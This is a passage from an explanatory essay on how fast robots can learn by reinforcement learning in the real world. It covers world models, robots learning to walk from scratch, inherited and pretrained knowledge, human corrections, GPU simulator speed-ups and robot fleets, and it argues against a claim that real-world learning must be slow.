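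Learning in fewer steps takes more computing time. A robot that acts every 50 milliseconds has to complete twenty updates between actions. The team's first version of the software managed 35 steps per second on a workstation but was too slow on the laptop they took outdoors, so computing speed limited the robot's learning until they optimised the software to handle 120. Their best version in PyTorch, another software library, reached only 7.5 steps per second, below the 20 that the robot required.

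In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) avoid this drawback with CrossQ, a variant of SAC that makes only one update per step. CrossQ normalises the critic's signals differently and removes the slowly changing copy. In their simulations, it learned a good walking policy after about one minute of training, while DroQ, the method that Smith and colleagues built on, took nearly five times as long. A high update ratio therefore saves steps, but is perhaps not the best way to do so. When steps are plentiful, the best ratio can even be below one. *Squint*, for example, runs 1,024 simulated copies and makes one update for every four steps.

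### Practising inside a learned model

A learner can also build a world model from its stored steps and practise in it. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) applied Dreamer, an algorithm of this kind, to four real robots.

With Dreamer, the robot repeatedly acts with its current policy and stores what happens. One part of the world model compresses each set of sensor readings into a short code, another learns to predict the next code from the current one and an action, and a third learns to predict the reward. The policy then trains on sequences that the model generates, thousands at a time on a single graphics processor, without moving the robot. Meanwhile, the robot keeps acting, and the new data correct the model's errors.

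Training a policy on a learned model's predictions saves real steps because the same data can help improve more than one policy. A motor moves an arm the same way whichever policy controls it, so experience from a clumsy policy can still improve a skilled one. But errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead, so Wu and colleagues limit the generated sequences to 16 steps and use a critic to estimate the reward beyond that. Even so, when they converted one sequence back into pictures, an orange ball had turned green along the way.

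Dreamer complicates the choice that Hong describes, because a robot that skips the engineers' simulator may still do most of its practice in a simulator it has built from its own experience. In the formulas for the two routes, the real steps needed to train that simulator replace almost all of the building time $B$.

### The Atari yardstick

Researchers have often used Atari games to measure progress in sample efficiency. The traditional allowance was 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames per second. A later test allows only 100,000 steps of four frames each, which is a little under two hours of play and one five-hundredth of the old allowance. The methods that do well under such limits combine the techniques above. Wu and colleagues chose Dreamer partly because it had learned video games from little experience and outperformed methods without a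 world model.

An emulator can be paused while the program learns, unlike the screen in front of the robot that Javed and colleagues built, so the program can train for a day on two hours of play. The test is good evidence that a learner can manage with few steps, but it doesn't show whether the learner could keep up with events that continue while it trains.

### Robots that learned from nothing

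Smith and colleagues trained a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, to walk, starting with an untrained network. The robot moved randomly for the first minute, then mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily. After ten it took large strides but could not keep its balance, and by fifteen it had adopted a more cautious gait and could walk without falling. The team repeated this four times on a flat floor, and each time the robot learned to walk in fewer than 20,000 steps. They then trained it from scratch on a memory-foam mattress, a thick layer of bark, a lawn and a hiking trail. Learning took about 20 minutes on each surface.

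Wu and colleagues gave the same model of robot a harder start by laying it on its back. With Dreamer, it rolled over within five minutes, could stand about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. When they pushed it with a pole, it needed only ten more minutes to learn to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. Ordinary SAC, with the same small amount of experience, learned to roll over but not to stand. *Real-World Training on the Double*, a summary of the work by Smith's team, notes that Dreamer used 3.6 times as many examples as their method. The comparison is not quite fair, because Smith's robot had a ready-made policy for getting up after a fall and didn't have to learn how.

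More recent work has extended such results and made them easier to repeat. In 2025 Bohlinger and colleagues reported eight minutes of raw training on another four-legged robot, with the task extended from walking forwards at a fixed speed to walking in any direction. In 2026 Lupu and colleagues ran five trials of tile coding and five of SAC on their main robot. All ten produced a walk, typically in about an hour. The robot covered only 2 to 4 centimetres per second with tile coding, but Lupu and colleagues wanted to show that researchers without a robotics background could get dependable results.

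Wu and colleagues also trained two robot arms to move objects from one bin to another using camera images. These took 8 and 10 hours, which looks like much less efficient learning. The step counts give a different impression:

| Learner | Task | Real steps | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Walking | 20,000 | 20 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Rolling over, standing, walking | 72,000 | 1 hour |
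| Wu and colleagues, faster arm | Moving balls between bins | about 58,000 | 8 hours |
| Wu and colleagues, slower arm | Moving a soft object between bins | about 18,000 | 10 hours |
| Lupu and colleagues, tile coding | Walking | about 7,200 | 1 hour |

The approximate figures are training time multiplied by the rate at which the robot chose actions. The slower arm used about as many steps as Smith's robot but took thirty times as long, because it chose an action only once every two seconds.

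These results show that a real robot can learn to walk in far fewer trials than a simulated one. The simulated controller for the A1 used 60,000 times as many steps as the real robot. It was also better, because it could handle many kinds of ground without further training, while the real robot learned each surface separately. But the real robot needed only about 100,000 steps for all five surfaces, and the simulated controller used 12,000 times as many. Twenty minutes of training on one robot is also less time than anyone would need to build a simulator.

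### What made these tasks easy

Walking suits this kind of learning unusually well. Smith's robot observed about 48 numbers at each step, including its joint angles and speeds, its tilt and which feet touched the ground. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains more than 12,000 numbers, and a network that learns from images must first learn which of them matter.

The reward was also dense, meaning that nearly every step received an informative score, which rose as the robot's speed got closer to the target. Walking is also repetitive, so one minute contains many attempts at much the same movement. Wu's faster arm, by contrast, received a reward only when it grasped or released a ball, and it took about two hours to begin improving. PPO and Rainbow, an off-policy method without a world model, never got beyond picking up a ball and dropping it in the same bin.

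Falls did little harm because the robot was small and the indoor floor had foam tiles. The robot also had a policy for getting up, so nobody had to set it on its feet after each fall. The learner could therefore explore by making thousands of bad movements. A heavier robot, or one on a stone floor, might have been damaged beyond repair during the same 20,000 steps.

The designers had also removed many bad movements in advance by restricting each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without this restriction. In early experiments, the robot learned to dive forwards because falling quickly onto its head counted as high forward speed, so the designers also had to correct the reward.

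Outside these conditions, successful learning from scratch is much rarer. According to *WorldSample* (2026), learning complex manipulation this way requires a massive number of physical trials. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) trained a two-armed mobile robot on tasks such as wiping a whiteboard in less than an hour of real interaction, but only after it had learned a set of useful movements in a rough simulator.

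Even the walking robots that learned "from nothing" relied on simulation. Smith and colleagues used a simulator to compare algorithms and settings, running each option ten times, before they trained the real robot. Lupu and colleagues chose their settings for tile coding by testing 100 combinations in simulation, also with ten runs each. If those 1,000 runs had each lasted 80 minutes, as the real trials did, they would have contained 55 days of experience. The real robot started with untrained weights, but its designers already knew which settings would work. A team without a simulator would have to guess such settings or find them by testing on the robot itself.

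## What a learner knows before its first real trial

A learner's trials become slower when it leaves the simulator, but that alone does not "reset" its learning, to use Hong's word. The change of environment erases nothing from the learner's weights, and the number of trials it still needs depends on what it already knows. In the notation used earlier, $N(J_0)$ is zero for a policy that already performs at the target level $J_0$ when it enters the real world. Learning starts from the beginning only if none of the earlier learning carries over.

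Hong comes close to conceding this when he notes that most people pick up the evolutionarily older senses and actions remarkably fast in infancy, and adds that this ability builds on hundreds of millions of years of inherited optimisation across many organisms in parallel. An infant practises in the same slow world as its remotest ancestors did, so if it learns faster than they evolved, the reason has to be what it starts with and how it learns.

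### What evolution had to find

Hong's evidence for the slow regime is biological evolution, but evolution had to develop much more than a robot does. Before any animal could learn to catch food, evolution had to produce senses, limbs, nerves and the ability to learn, without anyone setting a reward for intelligence. Engineers give a robot cameras, motors, a learning algorithm and a reward from its first day.

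Animals also start life with many abilities. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from a clever learning algorithm. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. His best example is burrowing in deer mice. Two closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

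He explains this with two imaginary species that reach the same adult performance. One performs at 98 per cent of that level from birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when the surroundings change faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

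Zador disputes a view he attributes to Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, that children learn mainly by finding structure in unlabelled experience. He admits that no known principle rules out an algorithm powerful enough for this, but objects that a colt has no time to use it. His objection is convincing for colts and spiders but less so for people, whom he calls an outlier because of their long immaturity. The dispute matters less to Hong's argument than it might seem, since a child who has spent months watching the world also brings knowledge to its first step.

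The genome a person inherits is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits per letter. Zador estimates that a list of the connections in a human brain would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times as many. The genome instead contains rules for wiring a brain, and Zador calls this limit on its size the genomic bottleneck.

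### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. The inner loop changes an animal's connections during its life, and the outer loop changes the wiring rules from one generation to the next. He compares the outer loop to reinforcement learning, with the number of offspring as the reward.

Evolution uses experience very inefficiently. An animal may make millions of decisions, but selection acts on little more than how many descendants it leaves, and the genome doesn't record which decisions helped. An off-policy learner can train on a single step hundreds of times, so even a robot that starts with untrained weights has a large advantage over evolution, regardless of how fast it moves.

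A machine can also pass on everything it has learned. Zador points out that engineers who reuse a network usually copy all or most of its connections, whereas an animal's offspring inherit only what fits in the genome. A self-modifying system that keeps its weights when it changes its code would lose nothing comparable to the learning that is lost when an animal dies.

A robot that inherits all its old weights may also inherit habits that suited only its old tasks. Zador suspects that the genomic bottleneck favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new circumstances. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, which develops his idea into an algorithm, also suggests that compressing a network into a small description favours simple circuits that can adapt to change.

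Hong's comparison holds in one respect, because evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals and no company can run that many robots. If a learner needs that kind of inherited knowledge, it will have to come from a cheaper source.

### Thousands of steps an hour

Even with what they inherit, human infants need a great deal of practice to walk well. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph, Cole and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted their steps and falls. Each recording lasted 15 to 60 minutes, according to Asian News International's *Babies learn to walk after dozens of falls per day*. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports that the sample included more than 130 infants in a laboratory playroom and another 15 at home.

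The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The daily totals in the newspaper, 14,208 steps and 102 falls, are these figures multiplied by six. A month at that rate would bring about 426,000 steps and 3,000 falls. The four-legged robots that learned from nothing walked after 20 minutes to an hour, so an inheritance clearly does not guarantee a short apprenticeship. (The infants had the harder problem, with two legs, a growing body and a room full of furniture. *Variety Wins*, a comparison of infant walking with soccer-playing robots, stresses that no step is ever repeated under exactly the same conditions.)

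Infants who had been walking for longer took more steps, went farther and fell less. They were also older and stronger, so a comparison like this can't show how much of the improvement came from practice. The figure of 426,000 steps also doesn't measure how much walking it takes to learn, because infants keep walking after they have learned.

In the same study, novice walkers covered more ground than expert crawlers, moved faster, and fell about as often, which may be why infants give up a skill they have mastered for one they have not. But the caution an infant learns while crawling does not always carry over to walking. An experienced crawler slides safely down a steep slope, yet in the first weeks of walking the same infant will often step over the edge, and an adult has to catch it.

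### A game without the usual cues

Researchers can't remove what an infant is born knowing, but they can make an adult's knowledge useless. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They changed the game's appearance or controls but kept the underlying structure, the reward and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 new players online for each version, who knew the arrow keys but were not told the goal.

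| What players could not rely on | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder with the up key alone | 3.6 | 6 |
| What objects mean (all are plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces allow standing or climbing | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What objects mean (dangers look like treats) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Similar things behaving similarly | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects standing out from the background | 7.7 | 20.2 |
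| All the visual cues at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when the objects appeared as plain blocks. General knowledge mattered more than specific knowledge, because players did worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what they were. In the last version, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from \$1 to \$2.25. If the slowest players quit, 20 minutes is an underestimate.

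The changes should hardly affect a learning program without such knowledge. The full game was too hard for the programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller version, where it needed about 4 million key presses. Masking the objects, their meaning or the usable surfaces did not significantly change that number. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled it, probably because the program used a convolutional network, which responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears on the screen. Even an untrained network can therefore have some knowledge built into its design.

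People finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses, less than a thousandth of the program's total. Redrawing the game without meaningful pictures raised their count only to 6,500, so much of the human advantage must have come from something other than recognizing the pictures. The experiment can't show whether this was other knowledge, such as that games have goals and that things fall down, or a better way of learning.

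### Twenty demonstrations and a person watching

A robot's closest equivalent to inherited knowledge is what engineers put into it before its first attempt. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that starts with a little knowledge from several sources and then learns entirely on real robot arms. Its tasks included pushing a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt over pulleys and knocking one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

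The robot processes camera images with a network already trained to recognise photographs, so it doesn't have to learn what edges and shapes are. An operator then steers the arm for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which are used to train a second network to tell them apart. This network supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. Finally, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of about ten seconds each, which add up to at most about five minutes of movement.

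After that the robot practises while an off-policy algorithm updates its policy. Half of every sample comes from a buffer of human data and half from a buffer of the robot's own experience. Early on, nearly all the robot's attempts fail and its own buffer contains almost no rewards, so the demonstrations provide the critic with examples of success and of the actions that came just before it.

A person watches the arm and uses a 3D mouse to take over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. The corrections go into both buffers, and the robot's own steps go only into the second. Luo and colleagues recommend short corrections over long interventions that carry the task to success, because the long ones make the critic overrate the states where they began and can make training unstable. The operator makes fewer corrections as the policy improves, until none are necessary.

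Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, including pauses and computation, and the timing belt took 6. In the final tests the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of every task, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent on each. Policies that imitated people succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, although for nearly all the tasks they were trained on the same number of trials and a similar number of corrections. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per task against 5.4. A policy that imitates a person also copies the person's hesitation, whereas one trained with a discounted reward gets more reward for finishing sooner.

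Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the human help on three tasks:

| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

This comparison comes close to directly testing whether prior knowledge reduces the number of trials, but it can't produce a ratio because the robot without human data never succeeded. As with the cube, a beginner rewarded only for finishing the task gets little information to learn from. On the two assembly tasks, ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections, which start from a mistake the robot has just made instead of showing what a competent person does.

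More recent systems keep much of this approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, then combines the robot's own trials with corrections a person makes using the same kind of mouse. It changes how the critic rates actions close to those the person chose. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes other methods that apply human corrections to pretrained vision-language-action models for using reinforcement learning to learn the whole task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the camera sees.

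### Practice for a robot that can already do the job

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. Physical Intelligence, a company that Levine co-founded, instead starts with one large model that can already attempt many tasks. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language model, which had learned from images and text from the web, and pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from various robots. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, and let it practise.

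Their method, RECAP, has to learn from a mixture of human demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own good and bad attempts. A person marks each trial as a success or a failure. Each step costs one point and a failure costs many more, so a second network, the value function $V$, in effect learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $h$ steps with what the value function expected:

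$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{h-1} r_{t+i} + V(o_{t+h}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, so $V(o_t) = -100$. Fifty steps later it predicts only 30 more. The advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. RECAP labels each action positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and always labels human corrections positive. The model then trains on all the data with the labels attached. When the robot goes back to work, the software gives the model the positive label, and the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Failed attempts remain useful because the model learns what distinguishes them from successful ones.

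Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 trials on four robots raised output by 50 per cent without any human corrections. For box assembly, which took two rounds of 960 trials, output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. A stricter test required the robot to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 trials, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

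These are small amounts of practice compared with the pretraining. Even if every box trial had used its full ten-minute limit, both rounds together would total 320 robot-hours, about 3 per cent of 10,000 hours. But Amin and colleagues had no untrained robot for comparison, so their results don't show how many trials the pretraining saved. On the easier laundry task, the success rate was near its maximum before practice, and practice mainly made the robot faster. People still had to judge trials, intervene and reset the scene.

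In a University of Southern California blog post, Zhang and Anwar describe ReWiND, a system that removes some of that labour. It learns to judge progress from video, using five demonstrations for each training task and a larger public collection of robot data. It also trains on successful videos played backwards, which show progress being lost. On a new task it needs only a written instruction to produce rewards, and an hour of real practice improved the robots' policies fivefold. Zhang and Anwar still describe resets as a large and obvious problem.

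Prior knowledge can sometimes replace a trial. Levine told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that language models now give robots a form of common sense, by which he means that they can make reasonable guesses about mistakes they have never made. A model that can read a slippery-floor sign can guess what will happen to a robot that walks across the floor. He offered this as a reason for optimism and gave no measurements.

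### Whether pretraining only moves the expense

Somebody had to gather all this experience. People operated the robots for Physical Intelligence's tens of thousands of hours, at real-world speed, and a robot that learns quickly afterwards depends on their work. QT-Opt, an early system for learning to grasp, used more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

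The reply is correct about the first task, but a pretrained model, like a simulator, only has to be built once. Suppose the pretraining takes 20,000 robot-hours and, as in the invented task used earlier, cuts the trials a robot needs from 100,000 to 10,000. At 15 seconds per trial, including the reset, that saves 375 hours per task, so the total time saved exceeds the pretraining time during the 54th task. For a robot with only one job, pretraining would take far more time than it saved. HIL-SERL avoids most of this problem because it needs so little task-specific data, though it still occupies a person for as long as the robot requires corrections.

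The reply gives less support to Hong's claim about speed, which concerns what happens once a system starts learning in the world. By then the earlier work is finished, and the system can use the result whoever did that work. Hong could answer that such a system never skipped simulation, because he counts bodies of text as simulations and these models draw on text. That answer is consistent, but it limits his claim to systems that enter the world knowing almost nothing, and nobody trying to learn quickly would choose to release such a system.

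### Tasks unlike the training data

A more serious limit is that past experience helps only where the new task resembles it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that recognises a new cup but doesn't know how to grip it. Zhang and Anwar report that minor changes to a task or its surroundings can make even the best pretrained models unreliable, so they want robots to keep learning where they work.

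Prior knowledge can also slow learners down or make them miss rewards. In Dubey and colleagues' game, players took longer when dangers looked like treats than when every object was a plain block. In a separate game with a robot and a princess, 30 people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

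Luo and colleagues found something similar on real arms when they tested residual reinforcement learning, which learns adjustments to an existing policy. Starting from a policy that had copied 200 demonstrations, the robot flipped the object in the pan 97 per cent of the time but never inserted the memory card. Learning from the same number of demonstrations without a copied policy had led to 48 per cent success at inserting the card. The residual method failed there because it had to build on the copied policy, which was not good enough for such precise work. HIL-SERL keeps its demonstrations as data that the critic can reassess, so the robot can abandon a person's way of doing the task when its own works better.

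## How fast trials can be run

Prior knowledge reduces the number of real trials a learner needs, but the remaining trials still take time. How much time depends on how long each trial lasts, how many can run at once, and how many must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result. Buying more robots increases only the number that can run at once.

### Trials that wait for other trials

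The earlier formula for the real route divided all the trials evenly among the robots, as if their order did not matter. But most learners work in rounds. The robots run $n$ trials under one policy, and then the learner spends a time $u$ calculating the next policy and sending it out. For $R$ rounds on $m$ robots, the total time is

$$T = R\left(\left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil (t+d) + u\right)$$

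where $t$ and $d$ are the trial and reset times, as before, and the half-brackets round up to a whole number. Extra robots reduce $n/m$, but the rounded figure cannot fall below one. Once every trial in a round has its own robot, training takes $R(t+d+u)$, no matter how many more robots the owner buys.

The hypothetical task used earlier needed 100,000 trials of 10 seconds, each followed by a 5-second reset. If the learner runs them in 1,000 rounds of 100 and takes a minute to update its policy after each round, one robot would finish in 18 days and a hundred robots in 21 hours. A thousand robots would also take 21 hours, because 900 would be idle. Larger rounds would use the spare robots and make each update more reliable, so the learner might need fewer rounds. But the rounds would still have to run in sequence, because the trials that expose a policy's faults can't be collected until that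 policy exists.

### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

A GPU simulator shortens each trial as well as running many at once, so its rounds are short too. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a comparison of such simulators, measures their speed in steps per second, added up over all the copies. Multiplying this by $\Delta t$, the simulated time that one step represents, gives the speed-up factor:

$$k = \frac{N_{\text{env}} \times N_{\text{step}}}{T_{\text{step}}}\,\Delta t$$

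Here $N_{\text{env}}$ is the number of copies, $N_{\text{step}}$ is the number of steps each copy completes, and $T_{\text{step}}$ is the wall-clock time they take.

The results vary greatly with the task. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) tests an engine for surgical robots on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) uses the same card to simulate the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) covers tasks such as landing a spacecraft. The last column below is calculated assuming fifty steps per simulated second.

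| Simulated task | Steps per second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart (*CRESSim-Neo*) | 2,030,000 | 40,600 |
| Humanoid with very simple collision shapes (*LocoMuJoCo*) | 340,000 | 6,800 |
| Landing (*Space Robotics Bench*) | over 100,000 | over 2,000 |
| Most walking and handling tasks (*Space Robotics Bench*) | about 15,000 | 300 |
| Pushing a soft object (*CRESSim-Neo*) | 8,860 | 177 |
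| Slowest tasks (*Space Robotics Bench*) | about 40 | 0.8 |

If a benchmark counts physics steps of 5 milliseconds instead of decisions, its speed-up is a quarter of the figure shown. Even without that correction, the slowest tasks run slower than real time. In the invented example, one real robot beat the simulator when the speed-up was below about 384, as it is in half the table's rows.

Adding copies speeds up simulation only up to a point. The pole-balancing task ran with 8,192 copies, but the soft-object simulation stopped getting faster at around 512. Each copy takes up memory and needs its own physics, image and sensor calculations, and whichever of these uses up the graphics card's capacity first sets the limit.

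Simulating contact takes a lot of computation because the engine has to find which parts are touching before it can calculate the forces between them. With full self-collision, the G1 has 502 pairs of shapes that might touch. One engine, MJX, checks every pair at every step, while MuJoCo Warp first discards the pairs that are far apart. *LocoMuJoCo* found MuJoCo Warp 17 to 50 times faster than MJX. Checking fewer pairs also saves time, and one version of the G1 lists only five. A simulator may therefore be fast partly because it leaves out collisions that a real robot would have.

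Calculating contact forces takes time too. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) timed two physics engines on 512 copies of a scene with stacked cubes, capsules and spheres. In MuJoCo Warp, the time per step often rose faster than the number of contacts. The paper's own engine treats each contact separately, so its time per step rose roughly in proportion to the number of contacts. It was about three times faster than MuJoCo Warp.

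*Squint* compared several image resolutions for a learner that uses a camera and found that it needed the same number of steps at each, but trained faster on smaller images. It therefore renders the scene at 128 by 128 pixels and shrinks the image to 16 by 16 before passing it to the network. Improvements to the training software alone made training more than five times faster. On most of the eight tasks, training converged in under 6 of the 15 minutes allowed.

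A simulator's top speed also excludes the time spent learning. The tests in *LocoMuJoCo* send the robot zero actions and update no policy. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used simulator from the chip company Nvidia, calculates speed by dividing the number of steps by simulation time plus learning time. It also notes that a single CPU core can limit the overall speed, because parts of the physics and the training loop still run on the CPU.

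*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post by the humanoid robot maker Figure, claims that running thousands of simulated robots in parallel produced years of walking in a few hours. If that meant two years in four hours, the speed-up would be about 4,400 times. That is plausible for a walking robot with simple collision shapes, but Figure gives no step counts or hardware details, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

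Older projects needed much more than computing speed. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* reports that OpenAI's robotic hand project had a team of 16 people and used 19 cameras around the real hand.

### Why fast simulators favour wasteful methods

Suppose one method needs 50 million steps and another needs 500,000. In a simulator, the first runs on thousands of copies at 100,000 steps per second, so it finishes in just over eight minutes. The second uses a single copy and updates its networks after every step, so it runs at 200 steps per second and takes about 42 minutes. On one real robot, both would run at 20 steps per second, so the first would take 29 days and the second about 7 hours.

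*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found the first half of this pattern in 18 simulated control tasks. It compared PPO with SAC and with TD-MPC2, a method that learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan. PPO ran on 2,048 copies of the simulation at once. On a task of spinning an object with a simulated finger, PPO reached high scores in less time, but SAC and TD-MPC2 needed fewer steps.

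The comparison favours PPO because SAC and TD-MPC2 each had only one copy of the environment. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing parallel versions next. *Squint* already reports such a test for learning from images, in which off-policy learners ran on 1,024 copies and outperformed PPO after the same 15 minutes. When the task was to place a cube in a container, plain SAC with *Squint*'s settings succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for PPO. Methods that can use many copies therefore benefit from fast simulation, and these include off-policy methods with the right settings.

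### A game with a fixed clock

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* reports training times for 10 million steps of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Training took about 0.3 days in simulation. It took 8 days with a camera added and the game still pausing until the learner had chosen an action. When the game ran continuously on a second computer at 60 frames per second, training took 19 days, about 64 times as long as in simulation.

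Nineteen days is roughly 165 milliseconds per step. An electronic device sent the key presses, and the designers set it to hold each key for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists. The device could press and release a key with almost no delay, so part of the 19 days comes from the decision to imitate a human player. A robot arm can't be sped up as much, because its motors and the objects it moves limit how fast it can work.

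Each step also produced less learning in the setups with physical parts. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, the learner in the full physical system reached about 0.49, the one with the camera 0.65 and the simulated one more than 11. Results from the platform support Hong's premise that reality is slow, but they come from only one game and a standard algorithm that needs many steps.

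### From seven robots to ninety-six

QT-Opt, the grasping system mentioned earlier, is the classic example of a robot fleet. In 2018 a team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, used seven robots to collect its 580,000 grasps. If each grasp had taken ten seconds, one robot would have needed 67 days of nonstop work, and seven robots a little under ten. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning While Deploying* that the early fleets mostly learned short tasks, largely from scratch.

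A fleet of 16 two-armed robots started with a pretrained vision-language-action model and practised eight tasks for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. All the robots shared one policy and received a new version every 50 training updates, and people could take over and correct them. Four of the tasks, such as brewing tea and making a cocktail, took three to five minutes per attempt. Three robots worked on each of these, so at four minutes an attempt they had time for at most about 180 attempts per task. The average score on these long tasks rose from 0.79 after training on stored data to 0.91 after the four hours of practice. People scored each stage of a task and gave half marks for an imperfect one, so these scores are not success rates.

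*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested how the size of a robot fleet affects learning. On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the starting policy succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time. Training with 16 robots raised this to 86.7 per cent, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3 per cent. The tests used two robots that had collected no training data. Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so the larger fleet gathered about six times as much experience in the same period. The comparison does not show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done as well.

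One 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, stopping from noon to one for the operators' lunch, which gave up to 660 robot-hours in one working day. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. But the robots sent in their trials independently, so the others kept working when one failed, and the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its robot time to faults. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet, doubling the number of robots would have roughly doubled the share of time lost.

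The fleet still had to wait for new policies. With 16 robots, the success rate was 75 per cent when a new policy was sent out every 100 training updates, 86.7 per cent at every 500 and 80 per cent at every 1,500. Each policy had 120 test trials, so the difference between 86.7 and 80 per cent could be chance. But the result at 100 updates suggests that replacing a policy before it has produced enough trials can also lower the success rate.

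*ENPIRE* (2026) measured the time saved directly. It gives each robot its own AI coding agent, which tries out changes to the training method. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to master Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, from about five hours to two. Inserting a pin took about 40 minutes instead of more than an hour and a half. Eight robots were therefore only about two and a half times as fast as one. If the time has a fixed part $a$ and a part $b$ that robots can share,

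$$T(m) = a + \frac{b}{m}$$

then the Push-T figures give $a \approx 1.6$ hours and $b \approx 3.4$ hours. On that assumption, even a thousand robots would need more than an hour and a half. Two measurements cannot confirm the formula, but they do contradict the idea that eight robots learn in an eighth of the time. Hong's unstated premise that a learner cannot run enough trials in parallel is still wrong for many tasks, since the fleets learned useful things in an afternoon.

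### When trials repeat one another

More trials also help less if they resemble one another. Robots with the same policy, the same table and the same phone box tend to succeed and fail in the same situations. If the results of any two trials have a correlation $\rho$, then $m$ trials are as useful for estimating an average as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.05$, 16 trials count as about 9 and 96 trials as about 17. No number of trials can count as more than 20.

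Real fleets vary more than this if their robots differ in calibration, lighting and the objects they handle, and that variety is one reason to use several robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies trained with human corrections on a single robot could do worse than the starting policy on three of the five tasks, perhaps because they adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The method without human corrections also reduced performance on two tasks when the fleet had only eight robots.

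The same work deals with repetition by choosing which trials to learn from. Most successful attempts at a task the robot can already do contain little that is new. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds from shortly before the end and looks for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trains more often on those moments, so one robot's failure can lead the policy to learn more from another robot's success. When the researchers instead sampled all successes equally, the policy trained by 16 robots succeeded only 64.2 per cent of the time, well below its starting level.

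Simulated copies of a robot can also repeat one another's trials. The robotics company Figure gives each simulated humanoid different physical parameters and exposes the copies to different terrain, slips and shoves, which makes their thousands of trials less alike.

### Software that learns from its users

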